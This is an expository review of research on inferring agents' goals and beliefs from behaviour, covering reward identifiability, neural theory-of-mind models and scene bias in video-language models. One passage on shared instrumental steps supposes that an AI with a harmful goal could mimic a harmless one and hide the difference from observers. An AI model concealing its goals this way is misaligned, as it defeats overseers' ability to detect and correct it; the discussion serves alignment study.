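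According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two environments are too similar to identify the reward if someone could shape it with one potential in the first and another in the second and get the same new reward in both. For example, if the coffee and the exit moved to the right together, the agent would follow them, and the observer would learn that it doesn't care about the left door, but not whether it wants the coffee or the exit. Cao and colleagues warn that if the environments differ only just enough, small errors in estimating the policy can produce large errors in the reward.

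The choice of environment can matter more than the amount of data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same kinds of square in different layouts. Feedback from one grid yields a reward that works in both, but even unlimited feedback from the other can leave a reward that fails in the first. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that a learned reward can carry over to new environments without being fully identified, provided the environments used for learning were different enough.

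### Context seen and context varied

These results separate two ways of using context. An observer who sees a coffee machine in the corridor at ten in the morning will guess that the agent wants coffee, because most people who go there at that hour do. The guess is sensible, but it is a prior based on other people, and nothing in this agent's behaviour has tested it. An observer who moves the machine and watches what the agent does gets evidence about this agent, because goals that used to lead to the same action now lead to different ones.

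The people in Iacoboni's scanner watched a hand take a teacup. The state of the table suggested a goal, but the hand's movement gave them no way to test it. The infants who watched a circle jump over a rectangle, and then saw the circle without the rectangle, had something closer to a test.

Context can vary without an experiment, as when the coffee machine breaks down. But the change must not depend on what the agent wants. If the building manager moves the machine to the right on days when staff are working late, an agent that goes right on those days may want coffee or may not want to go home. The agent can also help the observer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when a person and a robot share the person's reward and only the person knows it, the best strategies include teaching. For example, someone who fetches a coffee and returns to the desk shows that they were not just trying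 to leave.

### An agent that wants the opposite

So far the observer has known how the agent chooses. In Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the observer has to work that out as well. They divide an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill, bias and forgetfulness. The observer sees only the policy:

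π = p(R)

For any policy and any reward, some planner connects them, if only one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. One alternative is especially awkward. Define an opposite planner, −p, which treats every reward as if its sign were reversed. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

An agent that loves coffee and is good at getting it behaves exactly like one that hates coffee and always chooses what is worst for itself. In the office, this means changing the coffee's value from 2 to −2 and β from 1 to −1. The softmax rule multiplies the two, so every percentage in the table stays the same. Moving the coffee does not help tell the agents apart, because both will follow it.

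Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so uncertainty about the reward makes no difference to predicting the agent. It matters a great deal for helping the agent, because one agent would like a coffee brought to its desk and the other would like the coffee machine removed. They apply an earlier theorem to show that if the observer knows nothing about the true reward, then whatever it does, some reward exists under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could lose.

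When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They find that some useless explanations are about as simple as possible.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent actually does, 0 for anything else |
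| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent actually does, 0 for anything else |

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account of a person would be longer, because it would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. However, the lengths depend on the programming language. Their point about opposites is stronger, because reversing two signs takes very little code in any ordinary language, so we can't tell from simplicity whether someone loves coffee or hates it.

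Choosing between rewards that fit the same behaviour requires an assumption about how agents relate to their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree when they judge what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions. One example is the principle that agents pursue their goals roughly efficiently, known as the principle of rational action, which infants seem to apply to moving shapes. It rules out the hypothesis that an agent who keeps walking towards coffee hates it.

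Less extreme cases are harder. Someone who smokes every day may want to smoke, or may want to stop but keep failing to. If the observer asks them which it is, their answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume that it is honest and well informed.

Assumptions about how people behave can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate point out that most methods treat people as optimal apart from random errors, whereas real people are often wary of risk and put too much weight on the immediate future. They cite a 2021 study in which a wrong model of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, although the errors shrank as the model improved. They also report that researchers who tried to learn the model from data ran into serious practical difficulties.

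### Shared early steps

Writers on AI alignment also point out that many final goals call for the same early steps. Someone who hopes to open a bakery, emigrate or support a sick parent may begin by saving money. Each month's saving is about equally likely under any of these goals, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, and even many months of saving leave the odds about where they started. The more uses a resource has, the less we can infer from someone acquiring it. A deposit on an oven is much stronger evidence that someone plans to open a bakery than savings are, because savings could also pay for a plane ticket.

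An AI system with a harmful final goal might spend most of its time doing what a harmless one would, such as acquiring skills and computing power. Small details of its behaviour might still reveal the goal, just as a classifier could distinguish reaching to drink from reaching to pour. But an observer can't rely on these details, particularly if the system has a reason to hide the difference.

An agent's intention helps to predict what it will do next, even when the observer knows exactly what it has done. Suppose two neighbours clear snow from an old man's path, one out of kindness and one for pay, and then the pay stops. If kind people carry on 90% of the time and paid ones 10%, an observer who doesn't know which neighbour is which can only give each a 50% chance of carrying on. An observer who knows their motives can predict what each will do with 90% accuracy. The motive makes no difference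 to how clear the path is that day, but it matters to anyone relying on the neighbours the following week.

The end of the payments also reveals the motive, as moving the coffee does. If a neighbour still comes, the odds that they are kind rise from even to 9 to 1. But the old man learns this only once he depends on the answer. He could find out sooner by pretending the money had run out, but only if the neighbours believe him.

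### Whether there is a goal to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is pursuing a goal. They criticise a definition under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it optimises for that goal. Their main example is a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a maze.

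Some of their objections concern cases where the mouse's choices make no difference. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding it, so a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that wants cheese. They acknowledge a proposed remedy, which is to measure a system's abilities, calculate the best it could achieve with them, and compare this with what it does.

Rajcic and Søgaard consider it harder to decide how precisely to describe the mouse's goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, some ingredient of the cheese, or just to stop being hungry. With a second mouse, the calculations soon become unmanageable, because each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

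The philosopher Daniel Dennett's work suggests a reply. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of his position, explains that people attribute beliefs and desires to a system to predict it, and that whether they need to depends partly on what else they know. Martians who could calculate the movement of every particle could predict human behaviour without attributing desires to anyone. But how well an attribution predicts behaviour is a matter of fact, a view Dennett calls a "milder sort of realism".

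He also argues that the range of reasonable interpretations narrows as a system becomes richer. A simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank if someone connected it to different equipment. A system with many senses and many ways to act would detect and respond to such a change, so fewer interpretations fit it.

Changing the situation answers much of the objection about precision. An observer can swap the cheese for another piece, remove one ingredient, or feed the mouse beforehand, and each change separates descriptions that used to fit equally well. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every possible environment, either will do for prediction. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that any measurement depends on which goals the researcher thought to include, but so does any use of Bayes' rule, and this dependence does not make the comparison between those goals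 subjective.

Dennett's reply is weaker against Armstrong and Mindermann. He holds that a system's beliefs and desires are those in the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour, but we can predict a mouse's behaviour equally well by supposing that it loves cheese or that it hates cheese and always chooses badly. Dennett avoids this tie by assuming from the start that the system is rational and has the desires it ought to have. That is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs.

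## Neural networks that predict other agents, 2018 to 2026

In inverse planning, the researcher specifies how agents choose their actions. A neural network (a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights) can instead learn this by training on the behaviour of thousands of agents to predict what each will do next. The researcher doesn't have to specify that agents are efficient, or even that they have goals. But the network only has to predict behaviour, so good predictions don't show that it represents goals.

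### ToMnet

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, introduced a network of this kind called ToMnet. It watches agents move around a grid of 11 by 11 squares that contains walls and four coloured objects. In most of the experiments each agent prefers one object, and the episode ends when it takes any of the four. ToMnet has three parts, each a neural network:

character = f(past episode 1) + f(past episode 2) + …

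mental state = g(current episode so far, character)

prediction = h(current position and layout, character, mental state)

The character net, f, turns each past episode into a short list of numbers, and ToMnet adds these lists together. The mental state net, g, summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode. The prediction net, h, uses both results to predict the agent's next move, which object it will take, and which squares it will visit. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained all three parts together to make these predictions more accurate.

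Because ToMnet was trained on many different agents, its weights came to encode what those agents had in common rather than one agent's preferences. The character summary encoded what was particular to the observed agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the weights to a prior and the summary to a posterior.

The simplest ToMnet experiment shows what the network learns from a population. The agents had no goals and chose among five moves at random, each with its own fixed probabilities. In one population, almost every agent strongly favoured a single move, while in another, the agents' choices were much more mixed. If a new agent steps left once, Bayes' rule gives a 96% probability that it will step left again if it comes from the first population, but only 25% if it comes from the second. When trained on either population, ToMnet made predictions close to those of Bayes' rule.

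Past behaviour was more informative when agents had goals. In one experiment, a fifth of the agents received such a large penalty for each step that they usually took the nearest object. When shown an agent going a long way to reach the orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would go for orange again from anywhere in a new grid. When shown an agent taking a green object by the shortest path, ToMnet predicted that the agent would generally take whatever was nearby. Taking a nearby object is weak evidence of a preference, because an agent that was only avoiding the step penalty would do the same.

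ToMnet's predictions also reflected constraints on the agent. When walls shut an agent in with a blue object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would take it, even though the agent's past behaviour suggested that it preferred pink. This was the right prediction because taking any object ended the episode and spared the agent the penalty for more steps.

Rabinowitz and colleagues measured what each summary contributed by training versions of ToMnet without one or both. The agents in this test were neural networks that ToMnet had not seen in training. The table's first results column converts the reported error into the probability that ToMnet typically gave to the agent's actual next move. The second column shows an error, so lower is better.

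| Information available | Probability of the actual next move | Error in predicting which objects the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| Current position and layout only | 33% | 0.36 |
| Also the current episode so far | 38% | 0.30 |
| Also past episodes | 42% | 0.16 |
| Also both | 48% | 0.14 |

Past episodes reduced the error in predictions about objects by more than half, while the current episode made much less difference. This makes sense, because an agent's preferences stay the same from one episode to the next. ToMnet also relied heavily on its summary of the agent's character. When the researchers gave the full network a different agent's summary, the probability it assigned to the actual next move fell to 18%, slightly worse than guessing evenly among the five moves.

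### Mistaken agents

Rabinowitz and colleagues also adapted a classic test of whether children understand false beliefs. An agent sees its preferred blue object but must first walk to another square. While it is there, the objects sometimes swap places. If the agent is too far away to see the swap, it heads back to where the blue object was. ToMnet's input showed the whole grid, including the swap, but ToMnet still predicted that the agent would return to the old location, even when its training had included no swaps.

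ToMnet might only have learned that distant changes rarely affect what an agent does next. With that rule, it could get the right answer here without representing the agent's belief about where the object is. Its predictions also didn't exactly match what the agents could see, since it predicted that swaps somewhat out of view would still have some effect.

To make ToMnet report beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train the agents to state where they thought each object was, then train ToMnet to predict those statements. They acknowledge that this probably won't scale, because an observer in the real world can't look up what other people believe. Other researchers have since reused ToMnet's three-part design. *ToMCAT* (2025), for example, uses it to predict teammates.

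### Tests borrowed from infant research

ToMnet's tests mostly used agents from the same populations as its training, so its success did not show that it could apply what it had learned to unfamiliar situations. In 2021, two groups published harder tests based on experiments with infants.

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) showed networks eight short videos of an agent and then two possible endings. A network passed if it gave the implausible ending a higher surprise score, so guessing would score 50%. One task comes from a 1998 study by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, in which infants repeatedly saw a hand reach for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, even though reaching left was the more familiar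 movement. They seem to have understood the hand's goal as the ball rather than the location.

Three networks partly modelled on ToMnet did badly on this task. One scored 26.3%, well below chance, because it had learned where the agent usually went instead of which object it went for. The other two scored 48.3% and 47.6%, and tended to predict that the agent would go to the nearer object, regardless of which one it had preferred before. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) also notes that AI models often treat a location as the agent's goal.

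The 28,000 training episodes separately showed agents crossing the grid to reach a single object and agents choosing between two objects right beside them, and the test required the networks to combine the two. Memorising typical movements was enough for the training tasks, but an observer who represented the object as the goal would have expected the agent to follow it across the grid.

A year later, *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) applied inverse planning to the same tasks. The model uses the softmax rule, but infers both the agent's preferences and its efficiency (β) from the eight videos. If the agent wandered in those videos, the model lowers β and assigns a higher probability to another detour. It also rules out as goals any objects the agent can't reach.

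| What the task tests | Best of the three networks | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|
| The agent prefers an object, not a place | 48.3% | 99.7% |
| Different agents have different preferences | 50.3% | 99.2% |
| The agent settles for another object if it can't reach its favourite | 81.6% | 99.7% |
| The agent fetches a key only when it needs one | 79.9% | 98.5% |
| The agent takes an efficient route, unless it has been inefficient before | 88.8% | 96.0% |

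The comparison is unequal because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their model the exact positions of the objects and programmed in the rules of the grid, including how keys and locks work. The networks had to learn those rules from examples. The result shows that assumptions about goals and planning are enough to solve the tasks, but it doesn't show that a network couldn't learn them.

Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023) reported in *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* that a newer network, IRENE, could link preferences to particular agents. It set new records on three of the five tasks, improving on earlier results by up to 48.9%. Those earlier results must have come from other networks, because the inverse planning scores were at least 96%, too high to improve by that much.

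The other test, *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021), uses three-dimensional animations with walls, ramps and gaps. One scenario repeats the experiment in which infants inferred a hidden obstacle from a jump. In another, an agent climbs a medium-sized wall to reach one object but gives up on a second object behind a wall of the same size. The observer should then expect the agent to choose the first object when both are available. An extended version of ToMnet did reasonably well when the test scenes resembled those in training, but had trouble with new physical layouts and new scenarios. A version of inverse planning with built-in knowledge of physics transferred better.

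Both comparisons used small networks trained for the purpose several years ago, so the scores don't indicate what current AI systems can do. But they show that a network can predict familiar behaviour well without representing the agent's goal in a form the network can use in new situations.

### Twenty-four destinations

One response is to require the network to represent beliefs and desires separately. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated pedestrians. Each pedestrian walks to one of 24 destinations, four for each of six purposes such as eating, studying or exercising. It picks a purpose according to its preferences, then a place that suits the purpose and that it believes is open, and takes a nearly shortest route there. Every place is open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five are closed.

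The researchers trained four networks to predict the destination from the start of a walk:

- The trajectory-only network received just the current walk.
- The context network also received ten earlier walks by the same pedestrian and five recent ones.
- The labelled context network received the same walks, but also learned to predict the pedestrian's true preferences and beliefs, which the simulator supplied during training.
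- The belief-desire network learned from the same labels, but could use the earlier walks only through its own estimates of preferences and beliefs.

The belief-desire network therefore reduced a pedestrian's history to 48 numbers, its estimates of how much the pedestrian liked each place and whether they thought it was open. The two context networks passed on 128 numbers with no assigned meaning. No network received labels during testing. The table shows how often each network picked the right destination on new walks by the 15 pedestrians used in training.

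| Network | After 10% of the path | After 50% | After 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 6.1% | 28.0% | 51.5% |
| Context | 12.2% | 31.5% | 47.2% |
| Labelled context | 12.9% | 31.5% | 48.8% |
| Belief-desire | 13.9% | 36.3% | 58.5% |

After 10% of the path, the trajectory-only network was right little more often than the 4.2% expected from guessing, because the first few steps could lead to many destinations. Knowing a pedestrian's habits doubled the accuracy. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihoods of the different destinations were still similar, so most of the gain came from the better prior.

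But the networks made only simple use of this context. Picking the place the pedestrian had visited most often in the ten earlier walks was right 12.3% of the time, about as often as the context network. The belief-desire network's small lead at this point could easily be due to chance.

By 90% of the path, the context network had fallen behind the network with no context. This shouldn't happen to an observer who follows Bayes' rule, because strong evidence from the path would outweigh the pedestrian's habits. Doering and colleagues did not test why it happened. The 2,040 training walks may have been too few for the network to learn how much weight to give those 128 numbers at each stage of a walk. The network may also have learned patterns peculiar to the 15 pedestrians it trained on. Either problem should be smaller for a network that has to reduce the history to preferences and beliefs.

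The labelled context network was also behind at 90%, so labels alone did not solve the problem. The belief-desire network did much better and reached about 60% with 15 new pedestrians whose preferences it had never seen. But in a separate check with five random starting points per network, the labelled context network was right 25.3% of the time and the belief-desire network 19.6%. When the researchers simulated many more false beliefs, the two were about equal. Doering and colleagues argue that the distinctive benefit of the belief-desire structure is that people can edit the beliefs and desires. Given these results, they don't claim that the structure always makes predictions more accurate.

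They also tried inverse planning, with a prior based on each pedestrian's past visits and a model of how pedestrians choose routes. After half the path, it was right 34.8% of the time, slightly less often than the belief-desire network. After 90% of the path, it was right 67.7% of the time, so the route model was most useful once much of the pedestrian's movement had been observed.

### Editing a belief or a desire

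Doering and colleagues edited a desire by replacing the network's estimate of a pedestrian's preferences with its estimate for someone who wanted, for example, food. They left the observed path and the estimated beliefs unchanged. Halfway through the walk, the edit raised the probability of destinations that suited the new desire by about 15 percentage points on average, and by 34 points when the new preferences included only that desire. The network had evidently learned to use preferences in roughly the right way.

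Editing beliefs had much less effect. When the researchers marked the pedestrian's actual destination as closed and the other places of the same type as open, the probability of that destination fell by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. It should have fallen to zero, because pedestrians in the simulator never walk to a place they believe is closed. When the researchers averaged the results for each pedestrian, the effect remained clear only for the new ones.

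The network was also poor at inferring beliefs. It was right about 76% of the time when judging whether a pedestrian believed a place was open, but always answering "open" would have been right about 86% of the time. Unlike that baseline, the network did identify some of the places that pedestrians believed were closed. Removing beliefs from the network changed its accuracy at predicting destinations by less than a percentage point, whereas removing desires made its predictions much worse.

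A pedestrian's history gives only weak evidence of a false belief. Someone who has stopped visiting a café may think it has closed, or may have been busy. The network detected false beliefs better when the simulator made them more common, which suggests that a shortage of examples had also made them hard to detect.

A harder test is whether an edited network predicts what a pedestrian with the edited belief or desire would do. Doering and colleagues made the same change in the simulator and let it choose a new destination. The network's first choice matched that destination between 6% and 22% of the time, depending on the conditions, and its top five choices included it between 33% and 47% of the time. The predictions were better than chance on both measures, but far from reliable.

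The method also depends on labels that only a simulator can provide. Doering and colleagues suggest that in real data, the places people visit could stand in for their desires. People might reveal their beliefs by changing their route only after someone announces a closure. Treating visits as desires assumes that people go where they want to go, but someone may visit a gym every week because a doctor told them to.

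### Other people as computer programs

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) do not model beliefs or desires. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows simple scripts. A driver who sees someone step onto a crossing can predict that the person will cross without knowing where they are going or why.

Their method, ROTE, shows a large language model a record of what an agent has done and asks it to write many short Python programs that might produce that behaviour. ROTE then applies Bayes' rule to the programs:

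P(program | actions) ∝ P(program) × P(action 1 | program) × P(action 2 | program) × …

Shorter programs are meant to have a higher prior. Each program predicts one action at every step, and ROTE allows a small probability, ε, that the agent does something else. With six possible actions and ε set at 10%, for example, the predicted action has a probability of 90% and each of the others 2%. If the agent takes an action that program A predicted and program B did not, the odds of A over B are therefore multiplied by 45. ROTE predicts the next action by running the most probable programs and weighting each one's prediction in proportion to its probability.

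Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid where agents moved around and carried coloured blocks. The agents followed ten scripts, such as patrolling the grid or collecting the green blocks. ROTE predicted their actions better than a network based on ToMnet, a language model asked directly for the next action, and a method that combined a language model with inverse planning. The researchers also asked ten people to act out the same scripts, and 25 others to predict what people would do next. ROTE was about as accurate as the human predictors.

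Those results come from a setting that suits ROTE, because the people being predicted were acting out scripts. ROTE did better than human predictors on repetitive patterns such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", but humans were much better at predicting someone who was moving all the pink blocks to a corner. That task has a goal, and the right action depends on where the blocks are. Jha and colleagues suggest that more capable language models might close the gap.

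In another test, ROTE observed an agent for 20 steps, then predicted its next ten actions in a different grid without revising its programs. It was less accurate than before but still beat the other methods. In a simulated home, where robots and simulated people did chores, ROTE was also the best at predicting which of 19 tools or actions an agent would use next. Requiring its programs to follow a rigid sequence of states made it significantly worse in the home but did no harm with scripted agents in the grid.

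A program can include a goal, as in "find the nearest toy and put it on a chair", but it doesn't have to. For the office agent that always takes the left door, a preference for short programs may well favour "take the left door" over "go to the coffee machine", and the shorter program will make wrong predictions once someone moves the machine. Jha and colleagues suggest that if beliefs are just dispositions to act, inferring a program that captures those dispositions amounts to inferring beliefs. That is reasonable if the program predicts the agent's actions correctly in every situation, but a program that fits 20 steps in one grid may fail in other situations.

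### Shared activity in artificial networks

ToMnet only observes, but in an AI system that also acts, some of the same internal activity could serve both its own actions and those of others, as with mirror neurons. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, published in 2025, explores whether this could make AI systems more cooperative. In its experiments, small networks learned a cooperative game. They developed shared patterns of activity when they were a suitable size and their representations of themselves and the other player were linked. The hope is that a system that represents another's situation partly as its own will have a reason to help that doesn't depend on externally imposed rules.

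Shared activity alone does not show that a network represents the other player's goal. In a cooperative game, what is good for one player is often good for the other, so a unit active in both cases might track how well the game is going. Pomper's group raised a similar problem with monkeys, because the observing monkey also wanted the act to succeed. Or the unit might respond to something visible in both situations, such as an obstacle next to either player.

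Shared activity isn't necessary either. ToMnet never acts in the grid, so it has no actions of its own to match, but its character summaries still group agents by the object they prefer. The belief-desire network doesn't act either, and its predictions change sensibly when someone edits a desire.

Edits of this kind would be a better test of a network that itself acts. Suppose the network and another player are heading for different fruit. Researchers record the network's activity while it heads for a pear, then insert that activity into its representation of the other player, who has been heading for an apple. If the network now predicts that the other player will turn towards the pear, wherever the pear is, the activity represents a goal that the network can attribute to someone else. If it predicts only the movement that it made itself, the activity represents that movement.

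Even a network that passed this test might not be cooperative. A chess player needs to represent the opponent's goals in order to win. For a system to be helpful, its representation of another agent's goals would have to affect its own goals.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed how this might work in people in 2024 and revised his account in 2026. He distinguishes parts of the brain that learn a model of the world from parts, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supply innate drives. The learned model has no labels, so evolution could not have built in a drive that responds to the pattern of activity for "my friend is frightened". That pattern depends on what each person has learned.

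Byrnes's solution relies on labels that the brain can generate itself. When someone is frightened, the innate system registers the fear, and a predictor learns which patterns in the world model accompany it. Some of those patterns are also active when the person thinks about somebody else's fear, so the predictor responds then too. If a separate signal indicates that the person is thinking about someone else, the innate system can react differently than it would if the person were in danger. It might produce sympathy for a friend or satisfaction at an enemy's distress.

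In this account, shared activity is useful because it lets a simple drive get information from a complicated learned model. It could also reduce the need for the outside labels that Doering's network relies on, at least for feelings the observer has also had. But the signal would be about how someone feels, and people with the same feeling can want different things. Two people in a burning building may be equally frightened while one looks for the exit and the other looks for a child. To tell which is which, the observer would still need the learned model of what each is trying to do.

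## Video and language models that judge intention, 2019 to 2026

Computer models that label videos tend to rely on the setting and ignore what the person is doing, which researchers call scene bias. A model might recognise an operating theatre and answer "surgery" even if the surgeon were eating. Its prior is reasonable, since most people in operating theatres are there for surgery. An observer who only copies a surgeon's hand movements has the opposite problem, and cannot tell Dr Jekyll, who operates to heal, from Mr Hyde, who operates to hurt.

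### Labels taken from the scenery

Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, measured how much the scene gives away in UCF-101, a standard collection of 13,320 videos of 101 actions. They took a network trained to recognise types of place and fitted a simple classifier that guessed the action from the network's output. It was right 59.7% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. They define the scene bias of a collection as:

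scene bias = log(accuracy from the scene alone ÷ accuracy from guessing)

This gives 4.09 for UCF-101 and 1.26 for Diving48, in which every video shows a dive. A collection whose scenes reveal nothing about the action would score zero.

Choi and colleagues then tried to train the bias out of a network. They penalised it when its internal features revealed the type of scene, and when it gave a confident answer about a video in which they had masked the people. This raised its accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on UCF-101 and from 18.0% to 20.5% on Diving48. In general, the method helped more on datasets where the scene was a weaker clue to the action. But 20.5% is still poor, so discouraging the network from using the scene did little to teach it to distinguish dives.

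*Mimetics* (Weinzaepfel and Rogez, 2019) used Kinetics, a larger collection of videos covering 400 actions. A network trained on the original videos was right 74.5% of the time, and 38.7% of the time when grey boxes covered all the people. Another network, trained only on the videos with the people covered and so never shown a person, scored 65.7% on the originals.

Weinzaepfel and Rogez also collected 713 clips of people miming 50 of the actions. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 8.6% on these clips. It classified footballers miming bowling on a football pitch as "shooting goal", and someone miming piano playing on a cloth-covered table as "massage back".

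A network that relied on body posture did better, but scored only 14.2%. Mime artists exaggerate, and some of the 400 labels, such as those for eating different foods, are hard to tell apart without props. The posture network reached 25.1% when it had only the 50 mimed actions to choose from, so scene bias explains only part of the failure.

### Crossing movement with scene

To find out whether a model infers a person's goal from movement or context, researchers can show the same movement in different scenes and different movements in the same scene. In some combinations, the scene should suggest one goal and the movement another. Researchers also need two baselines: the person on a blank background, which leaves only the movement, and the scene without the person, which leaves only the context.

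Models that answer written questions need a further baseline with no video, because a question's wording can give away the answer. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, a 2026 paper, uses blank videos as this baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell as the blank video got longer, so the length of the blank video can affect the baseline.

Suppose a test shows people grasping cups at laid and messy tables, and the researchers know whether each person then drank or cleared up. A model given only the scene always predicts "drink" at the laid table and "clear" at the messy one. A model given only the movement predicts the intention correctly for 90% of the grasps.

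| Model | Scene and goal always agree | Scene and goal always conflict | They agree half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene only | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Movement only | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The scene might suggest the right goal in 80% of everyday videos. The scene-only model would then score 80% on them, and nobody could tell from that score that it ignores the hand.

A score of zero on conflicting pairs doesn't prove that a model ignores movement either. Suppose an observer reads 70% of grasps correctly, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, and has learned from experience that the scene favours the right goal by 4 to 1. If it combined the two using Bayes' rule, it would always choose the goal the scene favours, so it would also score 100% on matching pairs and 0% on conflicting ones. But at the laid table, it would give drinking a probability of 90% after a grasp that suggests drinking and 63%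 after a grasp that suggests the other goal. Researchers should therefore ask models for probabilities, or use movements clear enough to outweigh the scene.

### Mimes in the wrong room

The test in *MASH-VLM* (2025) includes two parts of this design: 719 videos of actions that are unusual for the scene, such as kicking a ball on a basketball court, and 601 videos of scenes in which nobody does anything.

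Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, came closer to the full design. They used motion capture to record 86 mimed actions and transferred each to an animated character, which let them place the same movement on a blank background, a matching one (a basketball court for a basketball shot) or a misleading one (a living room). Vision-language models, which take images or video along with text, chose from four descriptions, so guessing would score 25%.

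| Observer | Blank background | Matching background | Misleading background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.3% | 68.6% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 41.9% | 66.3% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL (7B) | 39.5% | 68.6% | 32.6% |
| People | 99.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% |

The background greatly affected the models but had almost no effect on people. When Gemini described the action without answer options, its accuracy was 51.2% with a matching background and 12.8% with a misleading one.

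The multiple-choice scores probably understate how strongly a misleading scene can influence a model. Cho and colleagues drew the wrong options at random from the other mimed actions, so the action that the living room suggested was often not on the list. In those cases, a model that relied only on the scene would have scored about 25% by guessing, instead of zero. None of the ten versions of each action shows the background without the character, so the results don't show how much of the 68.6% came from the scene alone.

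The blank background is the more informative condition because it shows that these models could barely read the movements. The researchers examined Gemini's reasoning and found that 80% of its failures came from describing the gestures wrongly and only 15% from misinterpreting a correct description. A model that reads movement this badly should rely on context. Training it to ignore the scene would remove its better source of evidence without improving how it reads movement.

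These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones handle conflict better. *Seeing vs. Believing* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 400 synthetic scenes that contradict common sense, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger. People were right about 95% of the time and the best proprietary model 88%, while standard open models performed at chance.

### Actions that the video does not show

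A model can also report an action because it would be normal in that setting. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MoHallBench*, asked ten open models whether everyday videos showed particular actions, including some that were common in that kind of scene but did not occur. The models confirmed 78% to 92% of the actions that occurred but rejected only 39% to 73% of those that did not, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also asked whether the video showed no one performing the action and averaged the two results, so a habit of saying yes can't explain the gap.

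One of the models, Qwen3-VL, rejected 66% of absent actions when they were least common in the scene and 49% when they were most common, which looks like scene bias. But among the common actions, it rejected 67% of those with a special link to the scene and only 42% of those that people perform nearly everywhere, such as picking something up. Its false reports seem to reflect what people do in general as well as what they do in a particular kind of room.

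Movement can mislead models too. Chen and colleagues cut videos of dives short, before the diver got to the pool's surface, and asked whether they showed the diver entering the water. Qwen3-VL answered correctly 80% of the time when the clip stopped after a tenth of the dive, but only 6% of the time when it stopped halfway. The model apparently predicted the entry and reported it as having already happened. People make a milder version of this mistake when they report that a reaching hand got closer to the expected object than it did.

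More detailed training data can make false reports worse. According to *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (Zhu, Huang and Zhao, 2026), models trained on richer descriptions of actions write longer, more specific accounts that include actions the video doesn't contain. Scenery stays in view throughout a video while a movement may last only a moment, so a model can reduce its training error more easily by linking descriptions to scenery than to movement.

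To address this, they insert each action clip at a random point among unrelated background clips and train the model to produce the original description. Combined with new training data and a reward for attending to the relevant parts of the video, this method raised a model's average score on a test of fine movement by three percentage points. But the inserted clip keeps its own scenery, so a model that finds the clip can still get the label from the basketball court. Showing the same movement on many backgrounds, as Cho and colleagues did, would remove that clue.

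### Small differences and two people

*VideoNet*, a 2026 test of specialised actions, compares models' performance on a whole video with their performance on its middle frame alone. Existing open models gained little from the whole video, which suggests that they recognise actions mainly from still images. OpenAI's GPT models gained more. A single frame shows posture as well as context, so the middle-frame test does not isolate the use of context.

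Judging how well someone performs a movement requires finer perception. *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?* (Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues, 2026) tested models on activities such as fitness exercises, figure skating and diving. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two families of open models did only slightly better than chance. Poor perception may not be the only cause, since a model also needs to know what good technique looks like. But reaches to drink and to pour differ by small changes in wrist height and hand angle, which a model that misses faults in a dive would probably also miss.

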